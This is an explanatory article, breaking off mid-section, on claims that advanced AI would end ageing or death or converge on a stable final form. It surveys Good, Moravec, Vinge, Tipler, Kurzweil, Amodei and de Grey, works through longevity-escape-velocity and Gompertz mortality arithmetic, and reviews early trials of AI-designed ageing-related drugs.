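# Whether advanced AI would end biological mortality or converge on a stable final form

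## What the two claims are and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Since the early 1960s, a small group of writers has linked two large predictions to it. One is that AGI, or the more powerful AI that would follow it, would end death. The other is that intelligent systems, once they could improve themselves, would all reach a single best form and stay in it. The people who did most to introduce these predictions were a statistician, a roboticist, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, a physicist and an inventor, none of whom specialised in the biology of ageing.

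Each prediction has several versions, some much stronger than others. Someone can believe that medicine will stop ageing but that immortality is impossible, or expect all advanced AIs to look alike but keep changing for as long as they exist. Much of the disagreement over both predictions comes from one side defending a weak version while the other attacks a strong one.

### What "ending death" could mean

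The weakest version of the mortality claim is that advanced AI would end ageing, the bodily decline that makes the yearly risk of death rise with age. The underlying risk, which doesn't depend on age, would remain. A stronger version is that death from any cause would become rare, and the strongest is that people would never die.

Actuaries can distinguish these using the mortality hazard, written h, which is the chance of dying per year for someone who has lived until then. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that in adults this hazard grows by a roughly constant proportion each year. His law is h(x) = a·e^(bx), where x is age, a sets the level of the hazard and b sets how steeply it climbs. In present-day adults the hazard doubles about every eight years, so b is about 0.087 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 8). Someone with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 at age 30 would face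 about 1 in 31 at 70, after five doublings, and about 1 in 4 at 94, after eight.

Ending ageing means setting b to zero from some age onward. The hazard, h, then stays at the level it had when the treatment took effect, and the mean remaining life is 1/h. This is because the share of a group still alive after t years is e^(−ht), and the area under that curve is the average number of years lived. At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, people would live another 1,000 years on average, though half would be dead after 693 years and about one in twenty would still be alive after 3,000. Remaining life expectancy would not fall with age, so a person of 900 could still expect to live another 1,000 years.

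Making death rare means lowering the hazard h itself, which requires preventing deaths from accidents, infections, murders and wars as well as from the diseases of old age. Cutting a constant hazard tenfold makes the mean life ten times longer, but everyone still dies eventually, however small the hazard is. No particular value of h marks the point at which death counts as rare, so this version of the claim is easy to assert but hard to test.

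A person can live forever only if the hazard keeps falling, and falls fast enough that all the future risk adds up to a finite total, H. The chance of never dying is then e^(−H). If the hazard starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every century, H is about 0.14 and a person has about an 87% chance of living forever. If the hazard falls more slowly, say in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the total grows without limit and everyone eventually dies, though after a very long time. Literal immortality is therefore a claim about every future cause of death, including whatever eventually happens to the stars, so no medical discovery could establish it.

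### What a "final form" could mean

The second prediction has three possible meanings. It can mean that all AI systems reach the same design, with AIs from different laboratories improving themselves until they run essentially the same program. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for a version of this. It can also mean that all systems reach the same goals, whatever their design, or that a whole civilisation reaches one unchanging state. Writers on the far future use the term "lock-in" for something close to this last meaning, a state of values or institutions that persists for an extremely long time and resists all change.

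None of these implies the others. Two copies of the same chess program have an identical design, but when one plays White and the other Black, they work toward opposite results. A civilisation could keep its laws unchanged for a million years while thousands of different kinds of mind lived under them.

Another distinction applies to all three, and it matters more than any other for judging the arguments. Convergence means that systems that start out different end up alike. Stability means that a system stays in a state once it gets there, whether or not others reach the same one. The two properties are separate, and all four combinations occur in everyday life.

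| | Stable: the state lasts | Not stable: change goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent: systems end up alike | Marbles let go anywhere in a bowl all come to rest at the bottom | Phone makers copy one another, so their phones look alike in any one year and different ten years later |
| Not convergent: systems stay different | Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and hardly any switches | Latin split into French, Spanish and Romanian, and all three are still changing |

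A final form, strictly speaking, is one that all systems reach (convergence) and none leaves (stability). Anyone who predicts one has to argue for both properties, and the usual arguments support only one at a time. If competition pushes every AI towards the same efficient design, we have a reason to expect convergence, but competition may also keep changing which design is most efficient. An AI that protects its goals from change is likely to be more stable, but this is also a reason to doubt convergence, since systems that began with different goals and protected them well would stay different.

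### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Both predictions lean on an older argument about machines that improve machines. Its standard statement is by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a few sentences, which break down into these steps:

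1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Later writers mostly use the word superintelligence for AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.)
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The better machines would be better designers too, so the process would repeat. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
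5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The process in steps 3 and 4 is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one.

Step 3 has a small gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still fail to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than humans could design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the next pair. His version of the argument has three premises: there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence, it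 will soon be extended to AI above the level of the cleverest human, and that will soon be amplified to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", by which he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

Chalmers acknowledged that his reasoning works only if intelligence is a real, single quantity, so that one system can have more of it than another. Someone who thinks intelligence is a bundle of unrelated skills can reject the argument from the start.

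Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers noted that this is physically impossible, since energy and signal speeds are finite. He concluded only that speed and intelligence might both be pushed towards the limits of what is physically possible, and that human brains are probably far from those limits.

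The argument implies that each generation of AI will be more capable than the last, but it doesn't establish by how much. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. If the first improvement adds 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, and the process levels off by itself. The prediction of a stable final form requires improvement to stop eventually.

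Good did not predict where this process would end. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that people would probably build it in their own image. Machines would design its successors, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" None of the argument's five steps is about cells, disease or death, so a conclusion about mortality needs a further premise, that enough intelligence would solve the problem.

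### How the two claims became attached to it

Good gave a first version of that premise three years before the famous paper. He had already sketched the explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a technical report on perceptrons (an early kind of artificial neural network). He expected that people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines, and that either a utopia or the extermination of the human race would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short essay for a popular collection, went further into the consequences. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at greater expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could teach it its own construction and ask it to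 design a larger and cheaper successor. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month". He also foresaw troubles, including overpopulation "owing to the elimination of disease".

That is a claim about disease, and Good did not extend it to ageing or to death in general. The essay also makes an early claim that resembles the final-form claim. Good thought machines would find it economical to communicate so closely that whether they were one machine or several would become a matter of definition. If America and Russia each built one, the two would presumably connect themselves into a single machine, and Good wanted the United Nations to control it. But his machines become one by joining, and he did not suggest that each would have reached the same design alone.

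He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An associate editor of the collection added in square brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, connected thinking machines to survival much more directly, through uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Moravec (1986) described the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that behaves like the clump and wires the program in parallel with the living tissue. The patient presses a button to switch between the two until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump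 and moves on to the next, keeping the patient conscious throughout, until the whole mind is running in the machine.

Once a mind is a program, it can have backups. "With enough copies, permanent death would be very unlikely," Moravec wrote. If each of three copies has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. Moravec's wording matches the version of the claim, set out above, in which death becomes rare. His argument depends on a philosophical premise he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, so preserving the process preserves the person. He knew that many people would object that the operation makes a copy and kills the patient, and he spent much of the essay answering them.

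Moravec's best-known statement is the book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, a magazine-length adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) explained why he expected intelligent machines. He compared the retina with computer programs that did roughly the same job of detecting spots, lines and motion, and estimated that its work was equivalent to about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. The cost of computing had fallen about a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate covered only hardware, and he admitted that software was another matter. He thought long life would lose much of its point for people who spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". He saw uploading as a way for people to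 keep up with AI, with survival as a further benefit.

Moravec also argued that every lineage would end up in the same place, a surprising view for a writer so often taken as a prophet of immortality. The argument appears in an article called "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson copied to a mailing list (Hanson 2000, *Re: Moravec article available*). Moravec reasoned that long-run survival requires change in directions not of one's own choosing, because competitors keep raising the standard, so an immortal "cannot hope to survive unchanged". He expected this same pressure to produce "the ultimate in convergent evolution". It therefore made no ultimate difference to him whether machines carried the human heritage forward alone or together with uploaded people, since the end results would be indistinguishable.

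This is convergence without stability, the phone makers' cell in the table. Moravec argued for it without data, and his argument has a weak step. In biology, competition makes species alike when they share a way of life, as with the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, and more different when they don't. Moravec himself wrote of competitors "for each niche", so a single outcome for everybody requires the extra assumption that all advanced minds would end up in one niche.

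According to Chalmers, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for the explosion in an opinion article of 1983. It reached a wider public ten years later through a longer paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In it, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he suggested that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge so closely with their computers as to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail at that point, and for that reason he said little about what would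 follow.

Vinge said only that immortality "would be achievable" if people could shape the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes, though readers often think he promised it. He immediately qualified immortality to mean a lifetime at least as long as the universe could be made to last. Elsewhere in the paper he listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes, and thought it might not be the most frightening one. He also doubted that a mind could live forever without growing into something else. His posthumans (beings descended or developed from humans whose capacities far exceed any present human's) would change endlessly, copying and merging parts of themselves and adjusting their size to suit the problem at hand. The paper describes a static world only as the future in which the Singularity fails to happen. In that future, computer hardware stops improving,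 nothing ever wakes up, and people enjoy a golden age that is also "an end of progress".

Vinge cited the physicist Freeman Dyson and a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler for the idea of a life as long as the universe. Tipler, a mathematical physicist, then published the most extreme form of both predictions in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. Intelligent life, by then spread throughout space and running on computers, would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others, and the resulting temperature differences would supply unlimited energy. Computation would speed up as the end approached, fitting an infinite number of thoughts into a finite time. All histories would meet at a single final point, which he named the Omega Point. Computers close to the end would have enough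 capacity to recreate everyone who had ever lived and give them a life that was endless from their own point of view.

In Tipler's scheme, death never comes and the universe moves toward a single final state. He based his case on cosmology rather than on Good's argument, and he needed intelligent machines mainly as inhabitants of a collapsing universe. Astronomers could therefore refute it. In 1998 two teams measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and most cosmologists now see no sign of the collapse that Tipler's scheme requires.

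The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected people to merge gradually with their technology, through microscopic machines in the blood and brain, until the non-biological part of each person did most of the thinking. He wrote that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. His account of the far future ends with intelligence spreading through the matter and energy of the universe. This is a single destination of a sort, but he described it as a process of expansion and gave no single design that every mind would adopt. His reasoning also differs from Good's. Chalmers, using a classification by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, placed Kurzweil in a school of "accelerating change", whose members extrapolate long trends in technology, and Good in the school of the intelligence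 explosion. He placed Vinge in a third school, which stresses the unpredictability of what follows.

As of October 2026, Good's loop is partly in place. At the leading AI companies, AI systems write much of the code and do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors, while people still set the research priorities and supervise the work. No company has publicly shown a system that designs a better successor without human help.

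## The case that advanced AI would end ageing

Optimists now bridge the gap between Good's argument and a conclusion about ageing in four steps:

1. Ageing is a build-up of damage in the body, or a loss of the regulation that keeps cells working properly, and medicine could in principle repair it.
2. The main obstacle is that nobody has yet discovered how.
3. Advanced AI would multiply the rate of discovery.
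4. Repairs would then arrive faster than people decline, so anyone who lived to receive the early ones would also live to receive the later ones.

The conclusion is the weakest version of the mortality claim, since it covers only ageing.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey worked out the steps about repair and its pace some twenty years ago, without relying on AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case for the steps about discovery in 2024. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and also founded a company that designs drugs with AI, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Like Good's 1962 claim, this covers ageing only if ageing counts as a disease. Kurzweil, who works at Google, addressed ageing directly in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), predicting that people who look after their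 health would reach longevity escape velocity by the early 2030s. At that point, medicine would add at least one year to their remaining life expectancy every calendar year.

Amodei and Hassabis both sell the technology they expect to cure people. Amodei wrote that AI companies talking about AI's benefits can "come off like propagandists", and he called his predictions guesses.

### Ageing as a repair problem

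In the early 2000s, most of the gerontologists who hoped to lengthen life wanted drugs that imitate the effects of a very low-calorie diet, which makes rodents and many other animals live longer. They often predicted a gain of about 20% in people and thought anything much larger was inconceivable. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) replied that such drugs only slow the build-up of damage. He proposed to remove the damage after it forms, and sorted it into seven kinds: cells that die and aren't replaced, worn-out cells that don't die, mutations in the cell nucleus, mutations in the mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy), waste inside cells, waste between cells, and chemical links that stiffen tissue.

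Repair is attractive because doctors who could clear the damage every couple of decades wouldn't need to understand or alter the metabolism that causes it. De Grey claimed that his approach could be extended to longer and longer lives "without recourse to further conceptual breakthroughs". That depends on the list being complete, or nearly so. Nobody has ever seen what goes wrong in a body aged 150, and de Grey simply expected researchers to find and fix new problems before they killed anyone.

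The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair has a different theory, that ageing is mainly a loss of information. Every cell carries nearly the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging (the epigenome) control which ones the cell uses. Sinclair thinks these marks become scrambled with age. A press release from Life Biosciences (2026), a company he co-founded, attributes ageing largely to the loss of this information, "not irreversible damage". If he is right, a single kind of treatment that resets the marks might achieve much of what de Grey's seven are meant to. Sinclair was once more cautious, and de Grey's 2004 article opens by criticising him for saying that medicine could add only about 30% to human life.

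De Grey said researchers would convince the public if they took healthy mice from a long-lived strain, started treatment at two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and tripled the time they had left. He gave this result a high probability within ten years if the work received perhaps $100 million a year. His programme never had that much money, so the forecast didn't get a fair test, but more than twenty years later no laboratory has reported such mice. The claim that medicine can repair ageing as a whole therefore remains a hypothesis, even in mice.

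### How AI would speed up discovery

De Grey thought human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could shorten that kind of wait. He assumed "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots and human assistants. Millions of copies would run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and inventing instruments, whereas most AI in biology had until then analysed data that people had collected.

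Amodei then asked how much extra intelligence would help. More pilots do little for an air force that is short of planes, and science may also be short of things other than intelligence. He listed five limits: the speed of the physical world, the supply of data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He accepted that cells and animals grow at their own pace, that biological data are often poor, and that many experiments have to be run in sequence.

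But he thought intelligence was scarce in biology all the same. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. He gave several reasons for thinking that more talent would bring more of them:

- The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or laboratory time.
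- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, and took another 25 years to see that they could use it that way.
- Many came from small projects that few people had thought promising.
- Most don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

He concluded that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubted that it could fit a century into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

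These reasons are suggestive but not strong. Researchers with one famous discovery attract money, equipment and good students, so they might make the next one even if talent mattered less than Amodei thinks. He also chose his cases from among the successes, such as CRISPR, which it seems someone clever enough could have thought of earlier. A fair count would include ideas that looked just as good but failed when tested. More intelligence might produce more of these failures as well as more successes.

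Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. One participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that he gave no reason why AI would stay only slightly better than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei accepts in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to build still better AI, but he expects a smaller effect than people imagine, because each extra unit of intelligence would help less once other things were scarce. He and his critics disagree about how soon progress will be limited by experiments rather than ideas.

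Amodei was not very worried about the speed of clinical trials. Many are slow, he argued, because they test drugs that barely work, and researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the benefit was large. He conceded that ageing is harder, since it takes decades. A trial that waited for people to die would take too long, so researchers need a biomarker, a measurement that shows within months whether someone is ageing more slowly. The biomarker must also track ageing reliably, because a drug might improve the measurement without slowing the person's ageing.

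Amodei's main prediction was that human lifespan would double, to about 150. He called this "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century and another century of progress would double it again. But the trend may be linear. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by a steady three months a year for 150 years. At that rate, another century would add 25 years, raising life expectancy from 75 to 100. Much of the earlier gain also came from preventing deaths in childhood, as Amodei acknowledged, and that gain can't be repeated.

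As further evidence, he wrote that some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal with a backbone can live that long, but not that anyone can give a 60-year-old human a comparable lifespan.

He thought that if people did reach 150, further advances might arrive in time for most of those alive today to live as long as they wanted, though he said there was no guarantee that this is biologically possible. He left uploading out of this forecast. He considered it almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely in the first five to ten years of powerful AI.

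Amodei repeated the lifespan prediction at Davos in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him as saying that a doubling is "not at all crazy" for anyone who thinks 100 years of ordinary science would achieve it. His 2026 essay about the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition of it. His predicted five to ten years begin only once such AI exists, so the slow progress of ageing medicine so far doesn't refute the prediction.

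### The arithmetic of escape velocity

De Grey's idea of escape velocity explains how people could outlive ageing before medicine had fully solved it. Take someone of about 50 with 30 years of expected life left. Each calendar year uses up one of those years, while research adds r years. After t years, what remains is

30 + (r − 1)t.

If r is less than 1, this reaches zero after 30/(1 − r) years.

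| Years that research adds per calendar year (r) | Time until the expected life runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 40 years |
| 0.3 | about 43 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | 300 years |
| 0.99 | 3,000 years |
| 1 or more | never |

Doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 gives this person 20 more years, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit. Bostrom's three months a year corresponds to r = 0.25. Multiplying that by Amodei's factor of ten gives r = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 1.

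However, the faster pace has to last. Suppose AI raises r to 2.5 for ten years, medicine uses up the easy discoveries, and r falls back to 0.25. After the ten good years, our 50-year-old has 45 years left instead of 30, which run out 60 years later, when they are 120. That would be an enormous change, but escape velocity requires the faster progress to continue for as long as people live, and Amodei's estimate covers 5 to 10 years.

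De Grey expected progress to continue because each success gives people time to benefit from the next. If the first therapies added 30% to healthy life, the people who received them would have about 20 more years to wait for better ones, which he called "an eternity in science". Gaining 20 years every 20 years corresponds to r = 1. De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, therefore distinguished escape velocity from complete control of ageing. He thought complete control would almost certainly take centuries, but he expected escape velocity within a few decades, once doctors could give middle-aged people 30 extra youthful years.

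De Grey also stated the condition in terms of the mortality hazard. Under Gompertz's law, an adult's hazard grows by about 9% a year, so it would stay constant if medical progress cut the death rate at every age by about 8% a year. He rounded the required cut to 10% and complained that the economists whose book he was reviewing had not considered anything faster than 2%. At 2%, a person's hazard would still double about every ten years, instead of every eight.

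The threshold can give people close in age very different lifespans. De Grey calculated that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to live to 150. People who were already frail when the first therapies came would gain perhaps 20 or 30 years and then die. Those a little younger would never become frail, so they would still be in good health when each later therapy arrived.

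The simple formula assumes that everyone uses up their expected years at the same rate, but life expectancy is an average, and someone with 30 expected years can die tomorrow. The formula also overstates how fast life expectancy falls. Remaining life expectancy e falls each year by 1 − h·e, where h is the mortality hazard, because the people still alive at the end of the year are the ones who avoided dying in it. An 80-year-old with a 5% hazard and nine expected years loses only about 0.55 of a year per year, so even quite old people could escape with r somewhat below 1.

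The formula leaves out other factors that make escape harder. The historical figure of 0.25 is for newborns and includes children saved by vaccines and clean water, so the gain for a 50-year-old has been smaller. Treatments may do less for people who already have a lot of damage, and they help only those who can get them. The formula also assumes that adding a year of life is as easy at 120 as at 80, but demographers have evidence that gains are already getting harder. If r comes only from treating ageing, it can't stay above 1 forever, because accidents and other causes of death that don't depend on age would still limit life expectancy after ageing had gone.

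### What AI has done for ageing medicine so far

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the AI-designed drug that has come furthest in this area. The disease scars the lungs and mostly affects older people, and half of patients die within three or four years. Insilico Medicine, which builds AI systems for drug discovery, used one system to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average for a comparable stage, from starting a project to naming a candidate, as two and a half to four years.

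Xu and colleagues published the phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, they randomly assigned 71 Chinese adults to four roughly equal groups. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo and the others took 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, all on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that patients taking 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. Seven patients, four of whom were also taking an older lung drug, nintedanib, stopped treatment because of liver toxicity.

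A gain is encouraging in a disease where existing drugs only slow the loss, but each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators asked for longer trials in larger and more varied groups from around the world. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a phase 3 trial that will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. This trial will be larger and longer but not international, since all 47 centres are in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Doctors treated the first patient in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026), far longer than AI took to find the target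 and design the molecule.

Insilico has also claimed that rentosertib may slow ageing itself. The evidence comes from ageing clocks, the kind of biomarker that Amodei thought the field most needed. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the type Insilico used, a statistical model that estimates a person's biological age from the levels of many proteins. Insilico's researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 of the trial's patients and fed the results to six such clocks, built by different groups using different methods. The largest effect came at week four in the group that took 30 mg twice a day. Clocks trained to predict calendar age put these patients 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

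The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told The Next Web that he found the agreement between six independent clocks more convincing than the size of the effect. That agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one clock produced the result. But all six clocks used the same blood samples from 42 sick people, so a chance difference between the groups or an effect of the disease could skew all of them. Lung fibrosis changes the proteins in the blood, so a drug that helped only the lungs could make a patient look younger on all six clocks.

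In the published review file for *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026), the referees raised this problem and several others. Each group had only about ten patients, and the analysis left out people who had stopped treatment because of severe side effects. On many clocks, the apparent rejuvenation shrank between week four and week twelve. The group whose lungs improved most, on 60 mg once a day, showed no clear benefit on the clocks trained to predict death. The researchers answered that lung improvement and clock improvement were only weakly correlated, which they took as a sign of a separate effect on ageing. With so few patients, the weak correlation could also come from noise in one or both measurements. Nobody has yet shown that rentosertib slows ageing in a healthy person, and the researchers accepted that a firm claim about ageing would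 require studies in people without the lung disease. They agreed to call the drug a candidate that needs further validation.

Other researchers are trying to reset old cells. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four proteins that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The process removes many signs of age, but it also erases the cell's identity, so a nerve cell stops being a nerve cell. In partial reprogramming, researchers use the proteins briefly, or use only some of them, in the hope of making the cell younger without erasing its identity.

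In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had invested, reported that they had used AI to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins. They trained a small version of a language model on protein data and used it to generate new variants. In human cells in the laboratory, the best variants produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural proteins did, and the treated cells showed fewer signs of DNA damage. This is good evidence that AI can improve a difficult protein. It is much weaker evidence about ageing, because the markers indicate how readily cells turn into stem cells, and a treatment for ageing has to stop before that happens. The new proteins would also need tests in animals before anyone could try them in people.

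The first human trial of partial reprogramming uses three of the four natural proteins that Yamanaka's team identified without AI. In January 2026 the American drug regulator allowed Life Biosciences to test ER-100, a gene therapy that carries the genes for them, in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that the company left out the fourth protein because of its links to cancer, and that it plans to include about 18 participants. Doctors inject the therapy once into one eye, and the patient then takes an antibiotic for several weeks to switch the genes on, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*. In earlier experiments, the method restored some vision in old mice and monkeys.

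The first patient received the injection in June 2026. In October, The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026) reported the company's interim results from three glaucoma patients on the lowest dose. The patients tolerated the treatment well, and the company saw some signals in tests of their field of vision. Three patients are too few to show that the therapy works, and the trial mainly tests safety.

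If ER-100 restores sight, it will support Sinclair's view that old cells can recover lost function, at least for one type of nerve cell. The researchers chose the eye partly because it is fairly isolated, so any harm should stay there. A treatment for ageing would have to reach most of the body's organs, and a cell reprogrammed too far in any of them could lose its function or start a tumour.

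## Why biology and medicine might hold AI back

Medicine has lengthened lives for nearly two centuries, but death records show no clear sign that it has slowed ageing. This is a problem for optimists, because lowering the risk of death without slowing its rise with age adds surprisingly few years.

### Why halving the risk of death adds only eight years

Suppose a treatment halves the mortality hazard at every age. Under Gompertz's law the new hazard is

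(a/2)·e^(bx) = a·e^(b(x − ln 2/b)),

because multiplying by one half is the same as multiplying by e^(−ln 2). The right-hand side is the old curve moved ln 2/b years to the right, and ln 2/b is the doubling time of about eight years. A treated person of 70 therefore has the hazard of an untreated person of 62. By 78, that person's hazard is back to what it was just before the treatment. A second halving adds another eight years, and so does a third.

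*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a Gompertz fit for American men in 2010–2019, with a = 0.000058 and b = 0.085. The table shows how different treatments would change that curve.

| Change to the curve | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Hazard halved at every age | 90 |
| Hazard cut tenfold at every age | 109 |
| Hazard cut a hundredfold at every age | 136 |
| Slope b halved from birth | 147 |

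If the slope stayed as it is, reaching Amodei's figure of 150 would require cutting the death rate at every age by a factor of about 340. Very long lives therefore require a flatter slope, starting early in life. A drug that halved the slope b from age 60 would add only ten years to the median lifespan, because the death rate would already be high when treatment began. A drug that set b to zero at 60 would leave half the group alive at 133.

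No treatment has flattened the slope in humans. Patricio (2025), in *The Rhythm of Aging*, studied deaths above age 80 in 12 countries and separated any lasting trend from the after-effects of wars and epidemics. The slope was about 0.102 for men and 0.107 for women, with no sustained change from one birth cohort to the next. These slopes are steeper than the American one because Patricio's model corrects for the early deaths of the frailest, which flatten the average curve. On this evidence, people now start to age later but age at the same pace. The method could miss a slow trend, because the smallest change it could detect was 0.76% to 2.67% per cohort, depending on the country. A decline of even 0.76% per cohort would lower the slope by almost a third over 50 cohorts.

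Comparisons between countries are no more encouraging. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *COMPENSATION EFFECT OF MORTALITY*, used life tables for 241 countries and regions and found that death rates climb more steeply with age where young adults' death rates are lower. The curves meet at about 95, as they did before the 1960s. *The Strehler-Mildvan mortality correlation arises from changes in the variability of ageing* attributes the pattern to differences in how much ageing varies between people. If everyone ages at a more similar rate, deaths bunch together and the curve looks steeper, so a steeper curve needn't mean that people in healthier countries age faster.

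The rise in the risk of death with age does seem to level off by itself at extreme ages, though some researchers blame errors in recorded ages. Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, estimated that the plateau starts after age 108 for people born in the early twentieth century. Studies with carefully checked ages put the hazard there at about 0.7 per year, which means that about half of those alive die within a year and the mean remaining life is about 17 months. A plateau would allow long life only if the hazard levelled off while it was still low.

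### Whether the gains are already slowing

In October 2024, S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in *Nature Aging*. They examined mortality data from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States. They measured how fast life expectancy was rising in each place, estimated the chance that a newborn would reach 100, and calculated how far death rates would have to fall to raise life expectancy by another year.

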